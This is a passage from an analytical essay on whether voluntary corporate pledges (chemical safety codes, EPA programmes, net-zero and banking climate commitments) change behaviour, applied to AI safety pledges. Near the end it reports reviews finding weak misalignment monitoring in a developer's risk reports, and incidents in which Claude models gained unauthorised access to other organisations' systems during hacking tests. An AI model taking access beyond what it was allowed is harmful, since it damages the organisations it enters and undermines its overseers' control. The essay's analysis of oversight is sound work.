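| Accidents in chemical processes, or involving breaches of safety rules related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These figures can't all be right. Every accident in the second row also counts in the first, so the second row can't have a higher rate, yet its estimated rate without the code is higher than the first row's. The results for the first two rows are statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the result for fatal accidents isn't significant even by that standard.

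Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched each member plant with similar non-member plants, which gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The members' actual rate was 1.59, so without the code it would have been 2.25, which makes the cut a little under 30%. Matching can't account for unmeasured differences between plants, so it may understate the benefit. The code probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

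The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the code may have worked only in its early years, or that other companies may have caught up.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code did more for safety than for pollution because the safety promise was cheaper to keep and breaking it cost more. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention. The code encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and face questions from their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often meant redesigning a production process or buying new equipment, and some of the releases were legal.

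### What certification changed

When Lenox's criticism of the code reached the press in 2002, Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied that the programme had changed significantly that year. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), he pointed to a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The association also had reason to change the code because regulations had come to require most of it. In 1988, 87% of the code went beyond what regulations required, but by 2002 only 25% did, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

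From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor, complete its first audit by the end of 2007, and renew its certificate every three years. If the lack of outside checks was the code's main weakness, members' pollution should then have started falling faster than other companies'.

Adding third-party certification to the chemical industry's voluntary program didn't reduce emissions or accidents, as far as researchers can tell. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents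 at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking management systems rather than emissions. Certification followed the model of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study. It didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions, so a plant with modest goals and good records could pass.

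More than 60% of members had also been checked before certification, through a voluntary review in the 1990s. A team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, visited each company. According to Nash, the teams checked whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, for instance, but not whether the plan worked. So the studies of certification measure the effect of replacing one check on procedures with a stricter one. They don't show what would have happened if auditors had measured pollution and the association had expelled the worst members.

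Canada's version of the code had external verification from 1994, and its association asked one member to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But Moffet and colleagues had no non-members to compare them with, and they note that legal limits, compulsory reporting and another voluntary programme contributed to the fall. Officials and environmental advocates they interviewed agreed with the industry that the code had got all the members to make cuts, rather than just a few leaders. That benefit is plausible, but interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison with non-members would have been.

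### How the 33/50 results shrank

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical goal, which was to cut total releases of 17 chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Roughly 1,300 companies joined, and together they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). But the goal was national. No company had to accept its own target, and any company could drop out without penalty. Those that joined got certificates and some good publicity.

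The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But the programme began in 1991 and measured progress from 1988. A company that had cut its releases from 100 tonnes to 60 by 1990 could join in 1991 with the first target already beaten. Its cuts would count towards the programme's success even if it made no more.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made an early attempt to isolate the programme's effect in the chemical industry, allowing for companies having chosen to join. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, report their result as a cut in toxic releases of about 28% over the first three years.

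Later researchers found reasons to doubt this figure. According to Coglianese and Nash, a 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna found that companies had made most of the cuts credited to the programme before it started. Once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for those earlier cuts and for changes affecting every company in a given year, the programme's apparent effect disappeared.

Another problem was that two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. In 2006, Gamper-Rabindran took those two out of the analysis, and the benefit that earlier studies had found in the chemical industry disappeared. The two chemicals made up about 14% of releases in 1988, according to EPA figures in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008). Their releases fell by 86% during the programme,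 while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. On those numbers, roughly a quarter of the total reduction came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway.

Some later studies still found an effect. Innes and Sam concluded in 2008 that the programme reduced emissions, mainly in 1991 and 1992. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

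Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a participant. The EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In their 2008 draft, Bi and Khanna matched participating companies to 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had signed up themselves. Earlier studies had treated all the plants as participants, which could hide a real effect at the plants that took part. In the draft, the plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did no better than plants that stayed out.

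Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also looked at individual plants but found no effect. They compared plants that made their own commitment with plants that didn't, in a sample of 2,034 whose parent companies had all joined. This shows that a plant's own commitment made little difference, but the study couldn't measure the effect of the parent company's pledge because every plant was covered by one.

Together, these studies suggest that the programme sped up cuts at some of the plants that joined early, but that the 28% estimate is too high. Zhang and Khanna's finding that only members with high emissions cut them also fits an uneven effect. Coglianese and Nash similarly conclude that when voluntary environmental programmes have a measurable effect of their own, it tends to be small.

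### Food companies that promised what they were already doing

The British government tried a similar approach to diet in England with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which it launched in 2011. Food companies signed pledges to make changes such as reducing salt, removing artificial trans fats and printing calorie counts on menus. Each company chose which pledges to sign and reported on its own progress, and the government set no penalty for failure.

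Cécile Knai and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the food pledges in 2015, using the plans and progress reports companies had submitted. They judged that most of the actions were clearly or possibly already under way, regardless of the deal. Many of the progress reports had too little detail to show how far companies had carried out their plans.

A supermarket that had arranged to remove trans fats from its products before it signed could comply perfectly even if the pledge changed nothing. The pledge might still have helped by keeping the supermarket from abandoning the plan when costs rose, but readers couldn't tell that from the company's reports. The AI pledges have the same weakness, since the signers were already doing some of what they promised.

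### What carries over to AI

Responsible Care resembles the AI pledges in that its members chose their own goals, reported on their own progress and faced little risk of expulsion. Its record is a reason to doubt that AI safety frameworks will lead companies to make expensive changes they wouldn't otherwise have made. The accident results are more encouraging, since they suggest a code can get executives to deal with dangers that would also hurt their own company. An AI company has good reason to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' systems, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. It has less reason to pay for protection against harms that nobody could trace back to it.

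The chemical results also show how certification can fail when auditors check only procedures. The September 2026 accord calls for its auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, but they need a way to tell effective controls from ineffective ones.

The Toxics Release Inventory gave researchers comparable data on members and non-members, starting before the code began. AI has no such measure, and nobody recorded comparable results for every developer before the first pledges in 2023. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Researchers still disagree about whether the code made pollution worse, even though the chemical industry is one of the most thoroughly measured in the United States.

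Counting serious accidents wouldn't solve the problem, because there are so few AI companies. The chemical study recorded 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or about 1.3 per 100 plants a year. If ten AI companies had accidents at the same rate, we would expect one about every eight years, or about every eleven if a pledge prevented 30% of them. It would take many decades to tell the difference.

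Minor incidents are more common, but the public often learns of them only because a company reports them. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous. King and Lenox raised the possibility that chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. A rise in reported AI incidents after a pledge could mean that the models have become more dangerous or that companies are monitoring them more closely.

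## What net-zero pledges did to corporate emissions

A net-zero pledge sets an amount and a date, whereas the chemical industry's code told companies to keep reducing pollution without saying by how much. The company promises that by a certain year, usually 2050, it will cut its greenhouse gas emissions to zero, after subtracting whatever it removes from the air or pays others to avoid. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) tracked these pledges at 1,972 large companies, most in high-emission industries. The number with a pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, or 63% of the sample.

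None of the 2050 pledges has come due yet, but many companies had earlier targets that ended in 2020. Emissions are measurable in tonnes, so researchers could compare what those companies promised with what they did.

### What a company promises

Two companies can both promise net zero and mean very different things. Accountants divide a company's emissions into Scope 1, which it releases itself, Scope 2, which comes from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3, which comes from its suppliers and customers. A carmaker's factories might emit 1 million tonnes a year, and generating its electricity might emit another million. Making the steel it buys and burning petrol in the cars it sells might add 98 million more. If its pledge covers only Scopes 1 and 2, the carmaker can meet it without cutting the other 98% of its emissions.

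Offsets loosen the promise further. An offset is a payment for someone else to cut or absorb emissions, for example by protecting a forest. If the carmaker still emits 2 million tonnes from its factories and electricity, it can buy 2 million tonnes of forest offsets and report zero. But if half of that forest would have been left standing anyway, the offsets prevented only 1 million tonnes of emissions. An offset's value, like a pledge's, depends on what would have happened without it.

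Some targets limit only a company's emissions per unit of output (its emissions intensity), so its total emissions can still grow. An airline that cuts its emissions per passenger-kilometre by 17% but flies 30% more passenger-kilometres emits 8% more in total.

The distant date also lets companies delay their cuts. Suppose two companies each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and promise to reach zero by 2050. One cuts steadily and emits 1,250 tonnes over the 25 years. The other changes nothing until 2045, then cuts quickly, and emits 2,250. Both keep their promise, but the second causes 80% more warming, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide released. Until the late 2040s, nobody could accuse the second company of breaking its promise, and by then the executives who made it would probably have retired.

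A company may delay cutting its emissions in good faith. As Dietz and Hastreiter point out, it may be waiting until cleaner technology gets cheaper or until it knows whether governments are serious about climate policy. But for many years, outsiders can't tell such a company from one that never meant to act. Interim targets, such as a 30% cut by 2030, help them tell the difference sooner.

### What happened to the 2020 targets

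*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, examined the results of targets that ended in 2020, using what companies had told CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. Of the 1,041 companies with such a target, 633 reported meeting it, 88 reported missing it, and 320 never reported a result.

In 2017, the airline Finnair said it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't include that target but had two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

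Some of the 320 companies may have met their targets without reporting it. The researchers checked 117 of them that had promised to cut their total emissions and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, or 28%, compared with the 8% that admitted it. This estimate is rough because companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

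Even on that estimate, more than two-thirds of the companies met their targets. But the companies set their own targets, and some probably chose ones they expected to meet anyway. The pandemic also shut factories and grounded planes in 2020, which made targets for total emissions that year easier to meet. The study measured how often companies kept their promises, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the promises reduced emissions.

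Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged in their reports that they had fallen short, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The press covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and the researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

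Lu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant change in share prices, environmental ratings or media image after companies missed their targets, and shareholders didn't file noticeably more environmental proposals. With only 88 companies, the study could have failed to detect a small penalty. But it did find that companies' media image and environmental ratings improved significantly when they first announced the targets.

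This is close to the worst case in the sign-or-keep example. The press exposed 3 of the 88 failures, or about 3%. At that rate, a company that would lose 30 units if exposed would lose an average of 1 by breaking its promise and 10 by keeping it.

Publicity may still hurt the few companies whose missed targets are reported. The three that made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market after the articles appeared, and both companies later received environmental proposals from shareholders. Share prices move for many reasons, so two cases prove little. But if the pattern is real, companies that disclose a missed target do worse than those that stay silent, which gives others a reason to keep quiet. Lu told Trellis that silence also keeps others from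 learning why a company missed its target, such as a lack of support from regulators.

### Whether approved targets lead to larger cuts

A company that wants its emissions target to look credible can have it approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which is run by CDP, the UN Global Compact and two environmental organisations. The company first signs a letter promising to set a target, then has 24 months to submit one (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024, *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*). The initiative checks whether the planned cuts are consistent with the science on limiting global warming. If they are, it validates and publishes the target. By early 2026, more than 10,000 companies, making up about 41% of the world's stock market value, had validated targets.

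Validation is an outside check of a company's target rather than its results, and the company gets it before making any of the promised cuts. In 2024 the initiative publicly marked the long-term commitments of Microsoft, Walmart and many others as removed because the companies had missed the deadline to submit targets. This was a real but mild sanction for submitting late, not for emitting too much.

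Companies with science-based targets cut their emissions by a quarter after the 2015 Paris Agreement, according to an analysis in BusinessGreen's *Firms with science-based targets have slashed emissions a quarter since Paris Agreement*. In a survey described in ESG Post's *Science-based targets strengthen business performance and climate impact*, 86% of companies said they had cut emissions faster after adopting a science-based target. Dietz and Hastreiter also cite earlier research in which companies with more demanding targets, or targets for total emissions, tended to do better.

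A selection effect could produce the same results. For instance, a power company that has already agreed to close its coal plants can promise deep cuts at no extra cost.

*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk) found that companies reduced their emissions after committing to do so, but that those that committed, especially to the most ambitious targets, already tended to have lower emissions. The effect on the emissions of companies as a whole was small. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) used difference-in-differences on more than 700 companies and found no consistent effect overall, though some companies that adopted science-based targets early improved their carbon performance after four or five years.

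Some other comparisons of similar companies are more favourable, and show members of the initiative cutting their direct emissions faster than non-members. Members also cut their Scope 2 emissions, but only when companies were credited for buying renewable energy certificates. When emissions were calculated from the actual mix of power on the local grid, there was no measurable improvement. A company can buy certificates without changing how much electricity it uses or where that electricity comes from, so part of the reported cut may not reflect a real fall in emissions.

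Dietz and Hastreiter studied long-term net-zero pledges. Companies that were about to make one already managed climate issues better than other companies, averaging 1.84 against 1.21 on a scale that gives more weight to difficult practices. The researchers therefore matched each pledging company with others of similar size, emissions, industry, region and management score, which brought the averages to 1.75 and 1.73. They then compared how the two groups' emissions changed after the pledge.

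In the years after companies made a pledge, their emissions mostly fell a little relative to those of the matched companies, but the estimates were so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Pledges that included Scope 3 didn't produce significantly larger cuts. In a separate sample of about 200 of the largest emitters, emissions per unit of physical output seemed to fall further, but that sample was too small for matching, so selection could explain the difference.

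After companies pledged, their management changed more clearly than their emissions did. They got better at demanding tasks such as setting an internal carbon price or planning for different climate scenarios. But some of the improvement began the year before the pledge, mainly among companies that pledged in 2021. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the pledges were "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative", and that companies often used them to announce a change already under way.

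That reading seems fair, but it may be too early to judge. The main emissions data end in 2023, three years after the 2020 pledges, and replacing a steelworks takes longer than that. Companies without pledges were also catching up on basic steps such as disclosing emissions. They may have done so because the pledges set a new norm, a benefit that comparing companies with and without pledges would miss. Or they may have been preparing for new disclosure laws, in which case the pledges would deserve no credit for the change.

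Campaigners who grade companies' climate plans are much less generous. A 2025 review by NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch found that none of 55 large companies had a strategy with high or even reasonable integrity, according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*. H&M, Stellantis and Apple were among the few rated moderate. NewClimate Institute blames a system that "rewards ambition over action" and thinks even many validated targets have loopholes. Another 2025 report found that about a third of companies didn't disclose Scope 3 emissions that were significant for their business (Insurance Journal, *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds*, 2025). Like SaferAI's scores for AI safety frameworks, these grades mostly measure whether a plan is good enough, not whether the company is keeping to it.

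### What banks did with their lending

Banks emit little themselves, but they decide which oil fields and wind farms get loans. In 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations. Members promised to bring their lending into line with net zero by 2050 and had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the industries where they could make the most difference. An outside body had to validate the targets within four years. The alliance could remove a bank that didn't report its progress, but it was less clear what would happen if a bank reported that it had made no progress.

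*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which it called one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, changed anything. It used the European Central Bank's confidential credit register, which records nearly every euro-area business that owes a bank more than €25,000. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. The members were far larger than the others, with average assets of €446 billion against €30 billion, and a larger share of their lending went to mining, which here includes oil and gas.

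Because members were so different from other banks before joining, the researchers made a three-way comparison. Suppose a bank joins and targets steelmakers, and its lending to them then grows by 2% while its lending to industries it hasn't targeted grows by 5%. If banks outside the alliance have the same 3-point gap, lending to steelmakers is probably just growing more slowly everywhere, and the estimated effect of joining is zero. The strictest version also compared loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year.

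The study found no sign that banks with net-zero pledges cut lending to the industries they had promised to clean up, and the data ruled out any relative cut larger than 2.7%. Worldwide, these banks didn't pull back from mining either, and they were about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to a new customer in a targeted industry. Their lending to renewable power projects was growing, but the growth didn't speed up after they joined.

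Sastry and colleagues also tested a defence that a bank could offer, that it helps more by keeping polluting customers and pressing them to change. Companies that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely than other companies to set a science-based target. For 844 borrowers covered by the European Union's carbon market, which requires companies to monitor their emissions, the best estimate was that having a member as their main bank cut emissions by about 1%, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 7% cut to a 6% rise. The evidence that lending didn't change is strong, but a modest effect on customers remains possible. The data stop in 2023, when ten of the 34 banks had not yet set targets for any industry.

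Members' environmental, social and governance ratings did improve, by more than half a grade on average. But this result compares members before and after the alliance began and includes no non-members, so part of the rise may reflect a general trend.

Kacperczyk and Peydró studied an earlier group of 27 banks that joined the SBTi, the first in 2015, when few others had made such promises. They found that these banks did change their lending.

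| | Kacperczyk and Peydró | Sastry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | SBTi, from 2015 | Net-Zero Banking Alliance, from 2021 |
| Banks that pledged | 27 | 34 |
| Loan data | Large loans shared among several banks | Nearly all loans to euro-area companies, and worldwide totals by industry |
| Credit to heavy polluters | Fell | No detectable change |
| Heavy polluters' or customers' own emissions | No detectable extra cut | No detectable change |

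After a bank made a net-zero pledge, its high-emitting past customers found it harder to borrow. A company with about 14 times the emissions of another ended up with roughly 5.5% less debt relative to it, nearly all because banks lent it less. It also invested about 4% less. But the heavy emitters didn't cut their emissions any more than cleaner companies did over the next three years. Their environmental ratings improved, mostly because they communicated better. The average customer of these banks appeared to cut its direct emissions by 29%, but that estimate is only weakly significant, and the cut was no larger where banks had reduced credit most.

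The banks seem to have had little trust in pledges. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that the banks cut credit most sharply to heavy emitters that had announced their own climate targets.

The early pledges changed lending, but the later ones apparently didn't. Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that a promise means more when few banks make it, and that the pledge became less binding once it was the norm. This fits the theory of pledges as clubs, in which membership can't distinguish a bank once every bank has joined. The early banks may also have decided to lend less to polluters first and signed the pledge as part of that decision. Their lending followed the same trend as other banks' until they signed, which rules out a gradual shift beforehand, but not a change of strategy in the same month. The two studies also use different loans. Large shared loans make up less than 15% of the lending that Sastry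 and colleagues examined, so a bank could cut back on those and lend more elsewhere to make up for it.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which draws on surveys of 644 bank executives and 4,719 companies in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than those that hadn't, and their borrowers were more likely to invest in green measures. But banks that care about the climate are probably more likely to sign, and executives may overstate how green their own practices are. Pledges may also have more effect where banks start out knowing little about climate issues, because joining gives them guidance they wouldn't otherwise have.

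### How the banking alliance closed

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise to expand drilling (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Membership had therefore become a legal and political risk. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the departures began in the United States and spread to Canada.

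The alliance responded by loosening its rules for members, partly to attract banks in countries with less ambitious climate policies, and 90% of the banks that voted supported the change, according to The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally*. In August 2025 it proposed to stop having members and provide guidance instead. It paused its work during the vote but urged banks to "remain steadfast in implementing their net-zero commitments", in the words of UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it. On 3 October, the roughly 120 remaining member banks voted to close it immediately.

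A similar alliance for asset managers had suspended its work that January, after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October, the group stopped requiring members to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported in 2025 that Wells Fargo had abandoned its 2030 and 2050 targets, but that the other five major American banks still had theirs. If Sastry and colleagues are right that membership hadn't changed what banks did with their money, the closure probably did little direct harm to the climate. But it ended the shared rules for setting and reporting on targets, four years after the alliance began and five years before its members' first targets were due.

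AI companies' safety pledges are harder to check than emissions pledges because safety has no standard unit like the tonne. But even though the emissions targets had a number, a deadline and a public database, the press noticed only 3 of the 88 admitted failures, so better measures of AI safety wouldn't be enough unless somebody also looked up the results and published them. There are only a few AI companies, and reporters and watchdog groups follow them closely, so a missed publication date is much more likely to make the news than a missed emissions target at one of a thousand manufacturers.

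## Whether pledges make people feel safer than they should

When a company promises to be careful, other people may take fewer precautions. If the company then isn't careful, those people could end up worse off than if it had promised nothing. Climate targets give some reason to worry about this, because companies' environmental ratings improved when they announced targets and didn't measurably fall when companies missed those targets.

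False assurance does harm only if someone trusts a pledge more than the evidence warrants, takes less care as a result, and thereby makes an accident or misuse more likely. Suppose a hospital reads that an AI company has promised to test its models, so it skips its own tests and connects a model to its patient records. The pledge did harm only if the hospital would otherwise have run the tests and found a problem. Evidence that people trust a company more after it makes a pledge is therefore not enough to show that the pledge did harm.

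### How much a signature should reassure anyone

Imagine 200 AI companies, half of them careful and half careless. A pledge attracts 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. There is also an outside check, which 95% of the careful companies and only 20% of the careless ones pass. Someone who knows nothing else about a company can work out how likely it is to be careful by counting:

| What the observer learns | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
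|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It signed | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| It didn't sign | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| It passed the check | 95 | 20 | 83% |

In this example, a signature raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to only 54%, because careless companies sign almost as readily as careful ones. A refusal is much more informative, though real companies may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

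A pledge misleads observers if they think a supplier that has only signed it is 83% likely to be careful, as one that has passed the check would be, when the actual figure is 54%. Suppose a careful supplier has a 1% chance of causing the hospital a serious incident each year, and a careless one has a 10% chance. The average risk is then about 5.1% for a supplier that has only signed the pledge and about 2.6% for one that has passed the check. A hospital that treats a pledge as if it were a passed check therefore faces about twice the risk it expects.

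The example assumes that signing changes nobody's behaviour. If the pledge made 20 of the 80 careless signers careful, 66% of signers would be careful, and the public would be right to trust them more. A check also helps little if many careless companies can pass it. If 60% of them could, a pass would raise the chance that a company is careful to only 61%.

### What people believe after a company makes a promise

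Experiments on consumer brands suggest that pledges make people think better of a company. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe two randomised studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population. In one study, they told some participants, but not others, about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Those who learned of the pledges thought the company more moral and credible, but they were no more likely to be persuaded by its stance on a proposed law.

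In the other study, participants who read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from a class of insecticides were more likely to believe the problem was already being fixed. That belief is closer to false assurance than a general liking for the company is, because people who think someone is dealing with a danger have less reason to guard against it.

Neither result shows that participants trusted the companies too much, because the extra trust would be justified if Coca-Cola and Walmart were doing what they described. Kim and colleagues also made Walmart's claims more credible by adding support from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, so participants weren't reacting to the company's word alone. A direct test would compare people who hear about an unchecked pledge, a checked pledge or no pledge. If the first two groups responded in the same way, they would be making the same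 mistake as the hospital.

The public already seems to discount AI companies' promises. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the September 2026 accord, nearly three in four respondents were worried about the companies' efforts, even though the companies had been signing safety pledges for three years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that pledges have falsely reassured most people, though people might have worried even more without the pledges, and many had probably never heard of them.

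### Who might take less care

Most people can do little to protect themselves from a dangerous AI model, so they have few precautions to relax. Parents are an exception, because they decide whether a child may use a chatbot. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI advertised to parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT came with parental controls and always-on protections for teenagers. A parent who believed this might supervise a child less closely.

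Business customers have more choices, such as which files an AI agent can open and whether a person must approve its actions. A large bank can test a model itself or write safety terms into its contract, but a small firm often has to rely on what the developer tells it, which probably makes it easier to mislead.

Investors can pay analysts to investigate a pledge, and some seem to do so. The banks that made early climate pledges cut lending most sharply to heavy polluters that had climate targets, which suggests the banks put little trust in those targets. In the chemical industry, though, an accident at one company hurt the others less after the Responsible Care code began. Investors' greater confidence may have been partly justified, since the code probably prevented some accidents.

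Employees see more than any other group, but usually only their own part of the company. A researcher might take a job, or decide against going to the press, because of a promise to pause. Some Anthropic employees reportedly described the company's old policy as firmly binding, and anyone who relied on that was disappointed in February 2026. But AI researchers as a group hardly seem complacent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees of the company warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control."

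The best evidence that pledges make anyone less careful is about government inspectors. They visited members of the EPA's 33/50 programme less often, and some low-emission members appeared to pollute more than they would have if they had not joined. Together, these findings come close to showing that a pledge can lead to relaxed oversight and then to harm. But the evidence of extra pollution was weak, and inspectors may have made fewer visits as a deliberate reward for joining rather than because they trusted members too much.

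Public officials have relied on company promises too. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed an agreement with the company. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Unlike a voluntary pledge, those commitments were binding. They may have made the restructuring easier to approve, but they didn't stop Bonta from investigating OpenAI the following year.

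### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to report regularly on the risks from its models. Readers of these reports see less of the evidence than Anthropic does, so the reports are a good place to look for a gap between the public and private evidence.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, among other topics. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that it would probably limit the harm from several milder kinds of misalignment. Overall, it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

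METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

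These judgements are compatible. A car with weak brakes is fairly safe at walking pace, but its safety record at that speed is little evidence of how safe it would be on a motorway. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, people should become less reassured as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader who saw only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. This is fairly direct evidence that a company's disclosures can create false assurance, although it doesn't show that any reader acted on it.

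The review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. To its credit, Anthropic did neither and allowed an unflattering assessment of its evidence to be published.

METR has disagreed with other parts of Anthropic's reports as well. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

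METR had much more access to Anthropic's data by then, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who worries about a race, but readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement. METR did at least have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

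There are also reasons to limit trust in METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a voluntary pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in the report that its reliance on good relations with companies had affected its process and some unflattering claims. It may also lack the tools for a firm verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If so, even an honest and independent evaluator might pass many careless companies, as in the example where a pass was worth only 61%.

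### Honest mistakes

A company can also reassure people wrongly without meaning to. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 records, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

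The July count was incomplete, apparently because Anthropic had searched quickly so that it could disclose quickly. Anyone who trusted the count was misled for several weeks. The mistake came to light during preparations for an outside review, before the reviewers had said anything.

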